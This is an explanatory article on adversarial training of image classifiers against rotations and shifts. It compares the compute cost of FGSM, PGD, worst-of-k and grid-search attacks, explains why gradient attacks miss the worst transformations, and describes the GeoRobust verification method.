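# How strong an attack to train against when the defender's compute is limited

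## Adversarial training and the two jobs an attack does

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to withstand inputs that someone has altered to fool it. During training, a second program searches for a small change to each input that makes the model do badly, and the model then learns the correct answer for the changed input. The program repeats this search for every input at every training step, so each search has to use little compute. Someone who tests the finished model, or wants to break it, can use far more compute on each input. The practical problem is how weak the training search can be before it makes the finished model worse.

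### An image that a small turn changes

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) studies how slightly rotating a picture and shifting it to one side affects image classifiers (neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list). In one example, the classifier labels the original picture "revolver" and the altered copy "mousetrap", although a person still sees the same revolver at a slight angle.

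The second picture is an adversarial example. For a classifier $C$ and an image $x$, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ that looks similar to $x$ but for which $C(x') \neq C(x)$. As Engstrom and colleagues admit, defining "looks similar" rigorously would require a formal account of human perception. Nobody has one, so researchers fix in advance a set of changes that they are confident leave the right answer the same, and count any error within that set against the model.

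Adversarial robustness matters for security and because a tilted camera can produce a harmful rotation without any attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add a statistical reason in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search for the worst input may find it.

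### Which changes count

For rotations and shifts, three numbers describe a change: an angle $\varphi$ and two shifts, $\delta u$ sideways and $\delta v$ up or down. With the centre of the image at $(0,0)$, the pixel at position $(u,v)$ moves to

$$\begin{bmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{bmatrix}.$$

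$T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\varphi)$ denotes the resulting image. Most pixels land between grid positions, so the software interpolates, and it fills the empty corners with black. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for an image 32 pixels wide.

The allowed versions of an image make up its transformation set. The term comes from *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019), which first defines it as the versions of one image that occur in the data. But the camera may already have tilted the picture, and the defender cannot tell by how much. Suppose natural tilts run from 15° left to 15° right. A picture at one extreme needs a turn of 30° to reach the other, so a search that must cover every case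 has to try 30° in both directions from whatever picture it starts with. In practice, defenders and testers search this wider, symmetric range as the transformation set. It is larger than necessary for most pictures, but it is the cautious choice because the worst loss over it is at least as high as the worst loss over the natural range.

The older and more common kind of change adds a small number to each pixel value without moving the picture. The changed picture is $x' = x + \delta$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A usual choice for small colour pictures is $\varepsilon = 8$ on a scale from 0 to 255. In a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the attacker can adjust 3,072 values, compared with three for a rotation and shift. A small rotation that looks harmless can alter many pixel values by far more than 8, so a bound on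 pixel changes excludes most rotations.

### The robust objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures how badly the model does on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the same form with one insertion. Writing $S(x)$ for the allowed versions of $x$, whether rotations or pixel changes, the defender wants to solve

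$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation, in brackets, holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed change to one input that raises the loss most. An attack is an attempt to find this change. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights so that even the worst change raises the loss only slightly. The formula is attractive because, if the maximum in the brackets is small enough for some input, no allowed change to that input fools the model, whichever method an attacker uses.

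The guarantee depends on finding the maximum loss, which is hard for a neural network because the loss is a complicated function of the input with many separate peaks. Carlini and colleagues note that the worst-case loss can often be computed in theory, for instance by brute force, but that this is usually intractable in practice. The known attacks are different ways of approximating it.

### Four ways to search

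The cheapest attack on pixels follows from pretending that the loss is a straight-line function of the input. Let $g = \nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ be the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Under the straight-line assumption a change $\delta$ raises the loss by $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ takes its full permitted size in the direction of the slope, which gives

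$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). It needs only one gradient calculation. The paper also uses a linear unit to explain why tiny changes do so much harm. If the unit has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the attack moves its output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. FGSM finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier. For a deep network it only approximates the worst case, and the approximation gets worse the more the loss curves.

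Goodfellow and colleagues developed FGSM partly to make adversarial training fast enough to be practical. Earlier researchers had already trained on adversarial examples, but each example required a compute-intensive constrained optimisation inside the training loop. Training with FGSM also involves regenerating the examples as the weights change, because an example that fooled an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one.

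Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several smaller steps and measures the slope again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{S(x)}$ is the projection, which returns the result to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. For pixel changes the projection just clips each value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The search usually starts from a random allowed point, and every extra step costs another gradient. (The word "descent" is a historical accident of sorts: the attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

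FGSM and PGD are both first-order attacks, meaning that they use gradients to find adversarial inputs. Spatial PGD does the same for rotations and shifts. The interpolation that produces the transformed image is differentiable, so the attack can compute gradients for the angle and the two shifts, and it adjusts those three numbers instead of changing pixel values directly.

Two other attacks don't use gradients. Grid search tries every combination from a fixed list of angles and shifts to find one that causes an error. Worst-of-k draws $k$ random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss. With $k=1$ it amounts to ordinary random augmentation of the training data, and as $k$ grows it approaches a full search. Both attacks need only the model's outputs, so anyone who can submit images and see the results can run them. Grid search is feasible only because rotations and shifts have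 so few parameters. Trying even two options for each of 3,072 pixel values would require $2^{3072}$ combinations.

### What training asks of an attack, and what testing asks

In each step of adversarial training with worst-of-10, the program draws ten transformations for every image in a batch, runs the model on all ten versions, and keeps the one with the highest loss, discarding the rest. It then computes how the loss on the kept versions depends on the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The search begins again on the next batch, with a slightly different model. Yang and colleagues train for 80,000 steps on 64 images at a time, so a single run requires about five million searches.

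An attack used during training (a training attack) must produce inputs that improve the model's weights, and it must use little enough compute that the defender can run it five million times. Whether it finds the worst rotation of a particular image at a particular step matters only through its effect on the final weights.

The tester runs the evaluation attack once on each test image, against a finished model with fixed weights, to find out whether any allowed change produces an error. If the attack misses an error, the tester counts the image as safe when it isn't. Carlini and colleagues call robustness "a negative goal" because a single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness. Yang and colleagues explicitly separate the evaluation attack from the training attack because the former, a grid search, is too slow to repeat at every training step.

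### Why a weak evaluation flatters the model

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated evaluation attack. When the attack is grid search, it is called grid accuracy. The definition includes the attack because an attack that misses errors overstates the model's worst-case accuracy. If 40 of 100 test images have a rotation in their transformation set that the model misclassifies, the true worst-case accuracy is 60%, but an attack that finds such a rotation for only 10 images gives a robust accuracy of 90%. An attack that stays within the allowed set can't understate worst-case accuracy, since every error it finds is real, so accuracy under any single attack of this kind is an upper bound. This applies to grid search too, which can miss a bad angle between two angles on its list.

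Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, state the point in terms of loss. Let $R(\theta)$ be the true adversarial risk, the quantity that the robust objective minimises, and let $\hat R(\theta,f)$ be the average loss on the inputs that a particular attack $f$ returns. Each of those inputs is one member of the allowed set, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum, and $\hat R \le R$. They call the difference the model's obscurity to the attack:

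$$\text{obscurity}(\theta,f) = R(\theta) - \hat R(\theta,f).$$

More test data will not close this gap. In ordinary testing, the sample average is an unbiased estimate, and a larger sample makes it more precise. With a weak attack, a larger sample also makes the estimate more precise, but it measures the model's performance against that attack rather than against the worst-case perturbation.

Testing with several attacks helps if their results are combined image by image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends taking the worst result for each image and then averaging over the images. Reporting only the error rate of the most successful attack can badly understate the model's vulnerability. If ten attacks each fool the model on a different tenth of the images, the best of them leaves accuracy at 90%, but the combined accuracy is zero. In general, the combined accuracy is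 still only an upper bound, because an untried attack might fool the model on more images.

The gap is more worrying when the same attack is used for both training and testing. Training against $f$ lowers $\hat R$, which by the definition above equals $R$ minus the obscurity. It can do this by making the model more robust or by making the remaining errors harder for $f$ to find, and the training signal doesn't distinguish between the two. One form of the second outcome is gradient masking, in which following the gradients no longer leads to the model's errors, although the errors are still there. The model would then appear robust when tested with the training attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence, and consider off-the-shelf attacks with default settings insufficient.

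One partial remedy, proposed in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), is to test the attack itself by modifying the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then checking whether the attack finds any. If it finds none, its failure on the original model is poor evidence of robustness. Another, for pixel changes, is AutoAttack, which many researchers now run. It is an ensemble of two automated PGD variants, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, and the Square Attack, with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 validation images per model. That is a reasonable amount of computation for testing a finished model, but far too much to run in every training step.

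### The defender's choice

So the defender tests with the strongest attack available and trains with one that needs less compute. If training compute is fixed, which attack should the defender train with, and how much robust accuracy does the defender lose by not training on the strongest one?

The number of errors an attack finds in a finished model measures how well it works for evaluation, but the defender needs an attack to train on. The robust objective gives some reason to choose the strongest attack by this measure that the compute budget allows, since a better search comes closer to the true inner maximum. But the assumption that strength in evaluation carries over to training is doubtful for rotations and shifts. First-order attacks are poor at finding the errors that a grid search finds in that setting, but it doesn't follow that they are poor to train on.

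## What it would cost to search every transformation during training

Grid search finds more harmful rotations and shifts than the other attacks do, but in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom and colleagues rule out training on it as "prohibitive". Their test grid has five values for each of the two shifts and 31 for the angle, which makes $5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$ versions of each image. For a picture 32 pixels wide, the grid points are 1.5 pixels and 2 degrees apart. They estimate that a grid search inside the training loop would multiply training time by roughly the size of the grid. Counting the operations gives a third to a half of that, which is still far too much for most defenders.

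### Counting passes

Nearly all the computation in training goes into forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs the model on one image and computes the loss. A backward pass works back through the layers and computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights or the input. Ordinary training runs one forward and one backward pass each time it uses an image.

Worst-of-10 spends ten forward passes to find the version with the highest loss, then one backward pass on that version to update the weights. Grid search works the same way with 775 forward passes. Each step of spatial PGD needs a gradient for the angle and the shifts, so it takes one pass in each direction, and training on the final image takes one more pair. If a backward pass costs as much as $b$ forward passes, the costs relative to ordinary training are

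$$\text{best of } k \text{ versions: } \frac{k+b}{1+b}, \qquad s \text{ steps of PGD: } s+1.$$

| Training attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Relative cost, $b=1$ | Relative cost, $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one random version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Worst-of-20 | 20 | 1 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| Spatial PGD, 5 steps | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Grid search, 775 versions | 775 | 1 | 388 | 259 |

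Spatial PGD takes little compute in training only because Yang and colleagues run it for just five steps. The 200-step version that Engstrom and colleagues use for testing would multiply the compute needed for training by 201.

Setting $b=1$ keeps the arithmetic simple, but in many networks a backward pass takes closer to twice the compute of a forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the output of each layer. The count also assumes that every attack gets the same number of training steps, that the program reuses the forward pass on the version it chose, and that rotating and shifting the images takes no time. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, also leave out the time spent transforming images, since the main processor can do that work while the graphics card trains the model.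 With 775 versions per image, the main processor might fall behind, and the grid would then take even longer than the table suggests.

Some defenders add an invariance regulariser, which penalises differences between the model's outputs for an image and for its transformed version. The model must also process the original image, which takes one extra forward and one extra backward pass. With $b=1$, this raises the compute for worst-of-10 from 5.5 to 6.5, consistent with the "minimal computational overhead" that Yang and colleagues claim for the regulariser. But it doubles the compute for a defender who trains on one random version per image.

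### The bill for one training run

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Over the 80,000 training steps that Yang and colleagues use, the model receives 5.12 million images in total, so each training picture comes up about 102 times. Ordinary training needs 10.24 million passes, half of them forward and half backward. A grid search each time would need

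$$5{,}120{,}000 \times 775 \approx 3.97 \text{ billion}$$

forward passes, plus the same 5.12 million backward passes as before. Dividing by 10.24 million gives the factor of 388.

If the defender instead has only as much compute as ordinary training uses, searching the grid would leave enough for about 206 training steps rather than 80,000. Training would cover roughly a quarter of the pictures once each, which is too little for a classifier to learn much.

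Grid training may be feasible for a small model if it only has to be done once. Gao and colleagues trained four CIFAR-10 models with worst-of-10 on a machine with two Titan V graphics cards, at an average of 192 minutes per model. Grid training takes 65 to 70 times as many passes, so each model would take about nine days. Their models for estimating age from a photograph of a face, which took 946 minutes, would need more than six weeks. A well-funded group could manage one nine-day run, but Yang and colleagues train each configuration five times and compare many configurations, and most of the work in developing a defence consists of repeated runs like these.

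### How well the count predicts measured time

Engstrom and colleagues say worst-of-10 training takes "roughly six" times as much compute as ordinary training. They explain this with the same count of ten forward passes and one backward pass, which gives 5.5 if the two kinds of pass take equal compute. Gao and colleagues instead add the ten forward passes of the search to the usual forward and backward pass, which gives exactly 6. Their tool, Sensei, also tests ten candidates per image. Its measured training time on three models was 5.6, 5.8 and 6.03 times that of standard training, so the assumption of equal compute seems to have been reasonable on their machine.

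The number of passes only approximates training time. Worst-of-10 and Sensei use the same number of passes, but on CIFAR-10 Worst-of-10 took 192 minutes on average and Sensei took 158. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 3 to 30, training took between 8.5 and 9.9 times as long. With $b=1$, the pass count increases by a factor of less than 8, so it may understate how fast training time grows for a large search.

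Yang and colleagues also timed their CIFAR-10 runs on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, and the pass count matches these times less well. They report that increasing $k$ to 20 takes about three times more training time, but don't make clear whether the comparison is with $k=10$ or $k=1$. The count gives a factor of 1.9 over worst-of-10 and 10.5 over one random version, and neither matches the reported increase. They also describe spatial PGD as taking about as long as worst-of-20, although it needs 12 passes per image and worst-of-20 needs 21. A likely reason is that a graphics card can process twenty versions of an image side by side, while each PGD step has to wait for the result of the previous one. The count is therefore good enough to separate 6 from 388, but not to determine whether worst-of-10 or five-step PGD is faster on a given machine.

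### Why a test can afford the grid

A test on CIFAR-10 runs the grid once for each of 10,000 pictures, which takes 7.75 million forward passes. That is less than the 10.24 million passes of one ordinary training run. Running the grid during training would take about 512 times as many passes as the test, because there are five times as many training pictures and each would be searched about 102 times instead of once.

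Testing a picture can also stop at the first version the model misclassifies, because one is enough to count the picture as an error. A search for the version with the highest loss has to try all 775 grid points.

However, compute also limits how fine a grid testers can use. Yang and colleagues tried a finer grid of 7,500 versions, with ten values for each shift and 75 for the angle, on a few of their models. The measured accuracy of three CIFAR-10 models fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. They judged the difference small and used the 775-point grid everywhere else to save compute.

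### More parameters

A grid with $m$ values for each of $n$ parameters has $m^n$ points. Halving the spacing along every parameter multiplies that number by about $2^n$, which is 8 for a rotation with two shifts and 64 for a transformation with six parameters.

Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, studies such a six-parameter case by adding a slant and separate horizontal and vertical scaling. Suppose the grid has only five values for each of the three new parameters. It then grows from 775 points to 96,875, and training on it would cost more than 48,000 times as much as ordinary training. Testing becomes a problem too, since a single test on 10,000 pictures would take about 95 times as many passes as an ordinary training run. For the six-parameter models Barbany Mayor reports worst-of-10 and worst-of-100 instead of grid search. The most robust of them, a classifier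 of handwritten digits, scored 76% against ten random draws and 40% against 100, so a full search would probably bring the figure down a good deal further. (Programs present the same difficulty in another form, because an attacker can chain several edits and the number of possible chains multiplies with each one.)

The price of a gradient step hardly depends on $n$, since one backward pass gives the slope for every parameter at once. This makes PGD affordable for thousands of pixel values, where the number of steps determines the cost. Random search also has a fixed price, but what the defender gets for it can shrink. If a share $p$ of the allowed transformations fools the model, $k$ random draws include at least one of them with probability

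$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Ten draws find an error 89% of the time when $p$ is 20%, and Engstrom and colleagues found that a significant fraction of images are at least that vulnerable. But if an error occurs only when each of $n$ parameters lies within a particular tenth of its range, then $p = 10^{-n}$. Ten draws then find an error about 1% of the time with three parameters and about 0.001% of the time with six.

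### Reusing old worst cases

The defender could try to save compute by running the grid once for each picture, storing the worst transformation, and training on it from then on. But a stored transformation goes out of date as the weights change, just as an FGSM example does. Suppose the model misclassifies a picture when it is turned 20° to the left or 25° to the right, and the loss is slightly higher for the left turn. Training on the left turn lowers the loss there, and soon the right turn is the worst case. The program then keeps training on the left turn even though the model has already learned to classify it.

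A stored case stays useful for longer when the losses change slowly. If a weight update changes the loss on every version of a picture by at most $\Delta$, the loss on the stored version is still within $2\Delta$ of the new maximum, because the stored version's loss can fall by $\Delta$ while another version's rises by $\Delta$. Stored cases should therefore last longer late in training, when updates are usually smaller. Early in training, they may become useless within a few passes through the data.

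As a compromise, the defender could run the grid search only occasionally. Keeping the total compute equal to that of worst-of-10 would allow a grid search on about one in 86 of the images that the model receives. In the CIFAR-10 example, each picture comes up about 102 times, so this allows little more than one grid search per picture in the whole run.

Gao and colleagues compared training on fixed worst-case variants with training on fresh ones. For the fixed variants, they trained a model on the original pictures, generated many variants of each, kept the one with the highest loss, and retrained for five more passes through the data with these variants added. Sensei searched again at every pass, with the same total number of variants. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 43.72% with fixed variants and 70.70% with fresh ones, and on four other datasets fresh variants were ahead by 10 to 12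 points. The age of the variants is probably not the only cause, because the retrained models saw altered pictures during only five passes, while Sensei used them almost from the start. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the gap comes from the variants' age.

Old worst cases are more useful as starting points for a new search. Sensei keeps a small population of transformations for each picture. On the next pass through the data, it makes ten new candidates, either by changing one parameter of an old transformation or by combining the parameters of two, and trains on the candidate with the highest loss. This takes as many forward passes as worst-of-10. After the first few passes through the data, Sensei found variants with higher losses than worst-of-10 did, and its models were about 4.6 points more robust on average.

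Barbany Mayor's method also stores a search state for each picture, because it assumes that the worst transformation changes smoothly from one pass to the next. It draws new candidates near the worst transformation found so far, widening the search after a success and narrowing it after a failure. With three parameters and ten candidates, the digit classifier reached a grid accuracy of 86.24%, against 87.16% for worst-of-10, so storing the search state did not improve accuracy. With six parameters, two of three training runs came close to worst-of-10 and the third failed badly. These models made only about 21 passes through the training data, which may have been too few for the stored searches to help, but the failed run suggests that the method is fragile.

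Gao and colleagues also save compute by skipping the search on pictures whose variants in the current population all have a very low loss. On CIFAR-10 this cut the average training time from 158 to 120 minutes and lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising the loss threshold to 0.1, so that more pictures were skipped, cut one CIFAR-10 model's training time to 1.34 times that of standard training, but its robust accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.74%. Skipping saved almost no time on the age-estimation models, because judging age from a face is so hard that few pictures had a low enough loss.

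## Why gradient attacks miss the worst rotations and translations

Spatial PGD misses most of the errors that a full grid search finds. It should be able to reach a harmful rotation with much less computation than the grid, because one backward pass gives the slope of the loss for the angle and both shifts. But when Engstrom and colleagues compared the attacks on thirteen models, ten random guesses found more errors than 200 gradient steps on every model.

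### From the loss to the angle

To rotate a picture, the software works out where each pixel of the new picture comes from in the old one. That position, $(p,q)$ measured from the centre, usually falls between pixels, so bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding values, giving closer pixels more weight.

Suppose that, along a single row, pixel 5 has the value 100 and pixel 6 has the value 140. The value at position 5.3 is $0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 140 = 112$. Moving the position to the right raises the value by 40 per pixel, the difference between the two neighbours. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows that in two dimensions the slope is a weighted average of two such differences. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) introduced the differentiable resampling step so that a network could learn to transform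 its own inputs.

When the angle $\varphi$ changes slightly, $(p,q)$ moves along a circle around the centre. With $\varphi$ in radians, $p$ changes at the rate $q$ and $q$ changes at the rate $-p$. Let $V_i$ be the value of pixel $i$ in the new picture and $g_i$ the slope of the loss with respect to that value. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi} = \sum_i g_i\left(q_i\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial p_i} - p_i\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial q_i}\right).$$

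Similar sums give the slopes for the two shifts. The backward pass through the network supplies the $g_i$, and the rest takes little computation.

Engstrom and colleagues start the attack from a random angle and random shifts and take 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter's range. On CIFAR-10 each step is 0.3° and 0.03 pixels, so 200 full steps could carry the picture from one end of the allowed range to the other, and the attack isn't limited by how far it can move. The attack needs 200 forward and 200 backward passes, in total about half as many as the grid and forty times as many as worst-of-10.

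### What each attack found

The table shows robust accuracy in percent for seven of the thirteen models. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes. "Augmented" models were trained on one random rotation and shift of each picture, and "pixel-trained" models were trained on PGD attacks that change pixel values.

| Model | Unattacked | One random version | First-order, 200 steps | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
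|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.92 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
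| MNIST, pixel-trained | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |

A tester who used only the first-order attack on the standard CIFAR-10 model would report a robust accuracy of 62.69%, but a grid search lowers accuracy to 2.80%. A single random rotation and translation lowers it to 60.93%, so the attack's 200 gradient steps apparently added nothing to their random starting point, even though they are meant to increase the loss. Part of the reason may be that a fixed step can overshoot a narrow peak in the loss.

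For the augmented ImageNet model, the first-order attack leaves accuracy at 66.05%, marginally above the unattacked 65.96%, while the grid cuts it in half. The first-order result alone would therefore make the model look robust to rotations. The model does better on randomly transformed pictures than on untouched ones, presumably because it trained on transformed ones, and the gradient steps did remove most of that gain.

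The CIFAR-10 model trained against pixel changes is evidence that the first-order attack isn't simply badly implemented. The attack lowered that model's accuracy to 33.24%, far below the 58.33% for one random rotation and translation of each image, so following the gradient can find errors. Perhaps training against pixel changes smooths the loss, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. But the same kind of training helped the attack much less on MNIST, where the attack left accuracy at 81.23% and grid search lowered it to 1.20%.

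None of these models was trained against spatial PGD, so they can't have learned to mask their gradients from it. At least part of the difficulty must come from how the loss depends on rotations and translations.

### Many low peaks and some flat ground

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation angle and horizontal translation for a few random images from each dataset. The surfaces have many local maxima, most of them low. Gradient steps climb to a nearby maximum and stop there, even if the loss is too low to cause an error. The MNIST surfaces have fewer maxima but contain large flat regions, where the gradient gives the attack almost no guidance.

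They also marked every angle that fools an ImageNet classifier for 50 random pictures. The harmful angles often form separate bands, with correctly classified angles in between. An attack that starts between two bands may have to pass through lower loss to reach either one, but gradient ascent chooses its steps to increase the loss. Random sampling avoids this problem because each draw is independent of the last. Ten random draws scatter over the whole range, while the 200 positions along a gradient path lie close together.

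The loss over pixel perturbations also has many local maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that the maxima PGD reaches from different starting points have similar values, so it matters little which one it reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that rotations and translations behave differently because they have so few parameters. They don't test this directly, but two arguments make it plausible.

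A gradient attack gets stuck at a point where the gradient is zero only if the loss curves downwards in every direction the attack can move. This can easily happen with the three parameters of a rotation and translation, but with 3,072 pixel values there is a better chance that at least one direction still increases the loss.

The other argument is that a small rotation can raise the loss much less than a small pixel attack. A pixel attack chooses the direction of change separately for each pixel, so under the straight-line assumption it raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$, and no terms cancel. A rotation changes all the pixels together, by amounts that depend on the image. Some terms in the formula for $\partial L/\partial\varphi$ are positive and others negative, and they largely cancel if the two kinds are about equally common. The remaining sum may poorly predict the effect of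 a larger rotation.

Interpolation may add to the problem. If pixel 7 in the example above has the value 90, the slope jumps from $+40$ to $-50$ as the position passes pixel 6. *Spatial Transformer Networks* acknowledges such breaks and uses sub-gradients, which extend the idea of a slope to functions with kinks. The slope at the start also depends only on differences between adjacent pixels, whereas a turn of 30° moves the corner of a 32-pixel picture by more than 11 pixels. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) calls the gradients from bilinear sampling poor and proposes a sampler that fits a straight line to several samples instead. A smoother sampler might therefore help a gradient attack, but the low peaks would remain because they are in the loss values themselves.

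More starting points would also help. An attack that starts from ten random transformations and keeps the worst version it finds must do at least as well as testing those ten transformations alone. But at 200 steps per start, it would need 4,000 passes per picture, about five times as many as the grid.

### Spatial PGD against a model trained on it

Yang and colleagues measured the gap on models trained on spatial PGD. One CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 91.83% on unaltered images, 89.87% under spatial PGD and 69.74% under the grid. The drop under spatial PGD was only about 9% of the drop under the grid. The share was about 7% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and 11% on CIFAR-100.

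They call spatial PGD "very weak" as an attack, and these figures support that, but the small number of steps may explain part of the result. The only version they describe takes five steps of 0.3° and 0.03 pixels. It can move a picture at most 1.5° and 0.15 pixels from its random start, so it is little more than a random transformation. A 200-step attack would probably have found more errors in the same models. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from training on spatial PGD, but it does show that spatial PGD is not a usable test of a finished model.

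### Errors between the grid points

Grid search also misses some of the worst rotations and translations. Yang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained on worst-of-10 with a finer grid, which checked nearly ten times as many versions of each image. Accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28%, which amounts to about 7% more errors. For models trained the same way, accuracy fell from 38.21% to 36.04% on CIFAR-100 and by less than half a percentage point on SVHN.

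Even the lower figures may be slightly too high. If both grids space their values evenly across the full range, the finer grid omits some of the coarser grid's values. Ten evenly spaced shifts from $-3$ to $3$ pixels leave out 0 and 1.5, which the five-value grid includes. Each grid could therefore catch errors that the other misses, and combining their results picture by picture would reveal any such errors.

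A loss of two points hardly affects the case against first-order attacks, because the gap there is as large as 20 points on the model trained on spatial PGD and almost 60 on the standard model. It matters more when the grid is used to rank two defences. The finer grid lowered accuracy by over a point more on some CIFAR-10 models than on others, so it could reverse the order of two defences a point apart.

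Grid search could also exaggerate the problem if some transformed images lost part of their subject over the edge. Engstrom and colleagues ruled out this explanation by adding a black border before the transformation, wide enough that nothing was cut off. Grid search still reduced a standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 6.55%. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy to 15.38%, less than half the 31.42% without the border.

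### GeoRobust

A tester can draw conclusions about the untested angles only by assuming a limit on how fast the model's output changes. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ changes its value by at most $Kd$. Wang and colleagues use this assumption in GeoRobust, a search that needs only the model's outputs. It builds on DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993 that doesn't require a value for $K$.

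GeoRobust rescales the allowed transformations to a box with sides of length 1 and the unaltered picture at its centre. It then looks for the lowest margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means an error. The search proceeds in rounds:

1. It divides a box into thirds along its longest sides and measures the margin at the centre of each new box.
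2. For a box of size $\sigma$ with margin $\ell$ at its centre, the margin inside can be no lower than $\ell - K\sigma$. Since $K$ is unknown, the search selects boxes for which this limit would be the lowest under some value of $K$.
3. It divides the selected boxes and repeats.

A small $K$ favours boxes with a low margin at the centre, and a large $K$ favours big, barely explored boxes. Each round therefore refines the best transformations so far and also explores other regions. Because the search always divides at least one of the largest boxes, it cannot get stuck permanently at a low local maximum as gradient ascent does. Wang and colleagues also select more boxes per round than DIRECT would, since a graphics card can test many transformations at once.

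If the margin is Lipschitz continuous, the gap between the lowest margin found after $T$ rounds and the true minimum is less than

$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}$$

for $n$ parameters. With three parameters, halving this limit takes about eight times as many rounds. In the worst case GeoRobust thus faces the same growth in cost as a grid, and its advantage has to come from typical cases.

Wang and colleagues tested it on an ImageNet classifier with an unattacked accuracy of 74%, allowing rotations up to 20° and shifts up to 22.4 pixels. GeoRobust put the robust accuracy at 46% in 4.1 seconds per picture. A grid of 10,000 versions gave 49% in 29.3 seconds, and 6,000 random draws gave 51% in 14.4 seconds. When they allowed changes of scale as well, GeoRobust and the grid both gave 46%, but the grid, now with 100,000 versions, took 251.3 seconds and GeoRobust took 4.5. (A grid is not always the stronger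 attack when parameters multiply: with colour changes added to rotations, gradients can find more errors.)

GeoRobust's 46% for rotations and shifts is a "verified" accuracy, which counts a picture as safe only if the estimated lower limit on its margin stays above zero. A picture therefore counts as a failure even if the search neither found an error nor ruled one out, so the 46% doesn't prove that GeoRobust found errors that the grid missed. In a separate test of 18 ImageNet classifiers, Wang and colleagues report both accuracy under attack and verified accuracy, and the verified figure is 1.6 to 22.9 points lower.

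"Verified" is also too strong a word, because GeoRobust estimates the lower limit from the steepest change between versions it has tested, and the margin could change faster somewhere else. A firmer guarantee requires calculating limits that hold for every transformation in the range. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* by enclosing the possible values of each pixel between sets of straight-line limits. Their method settles up to 32% more cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier ones.

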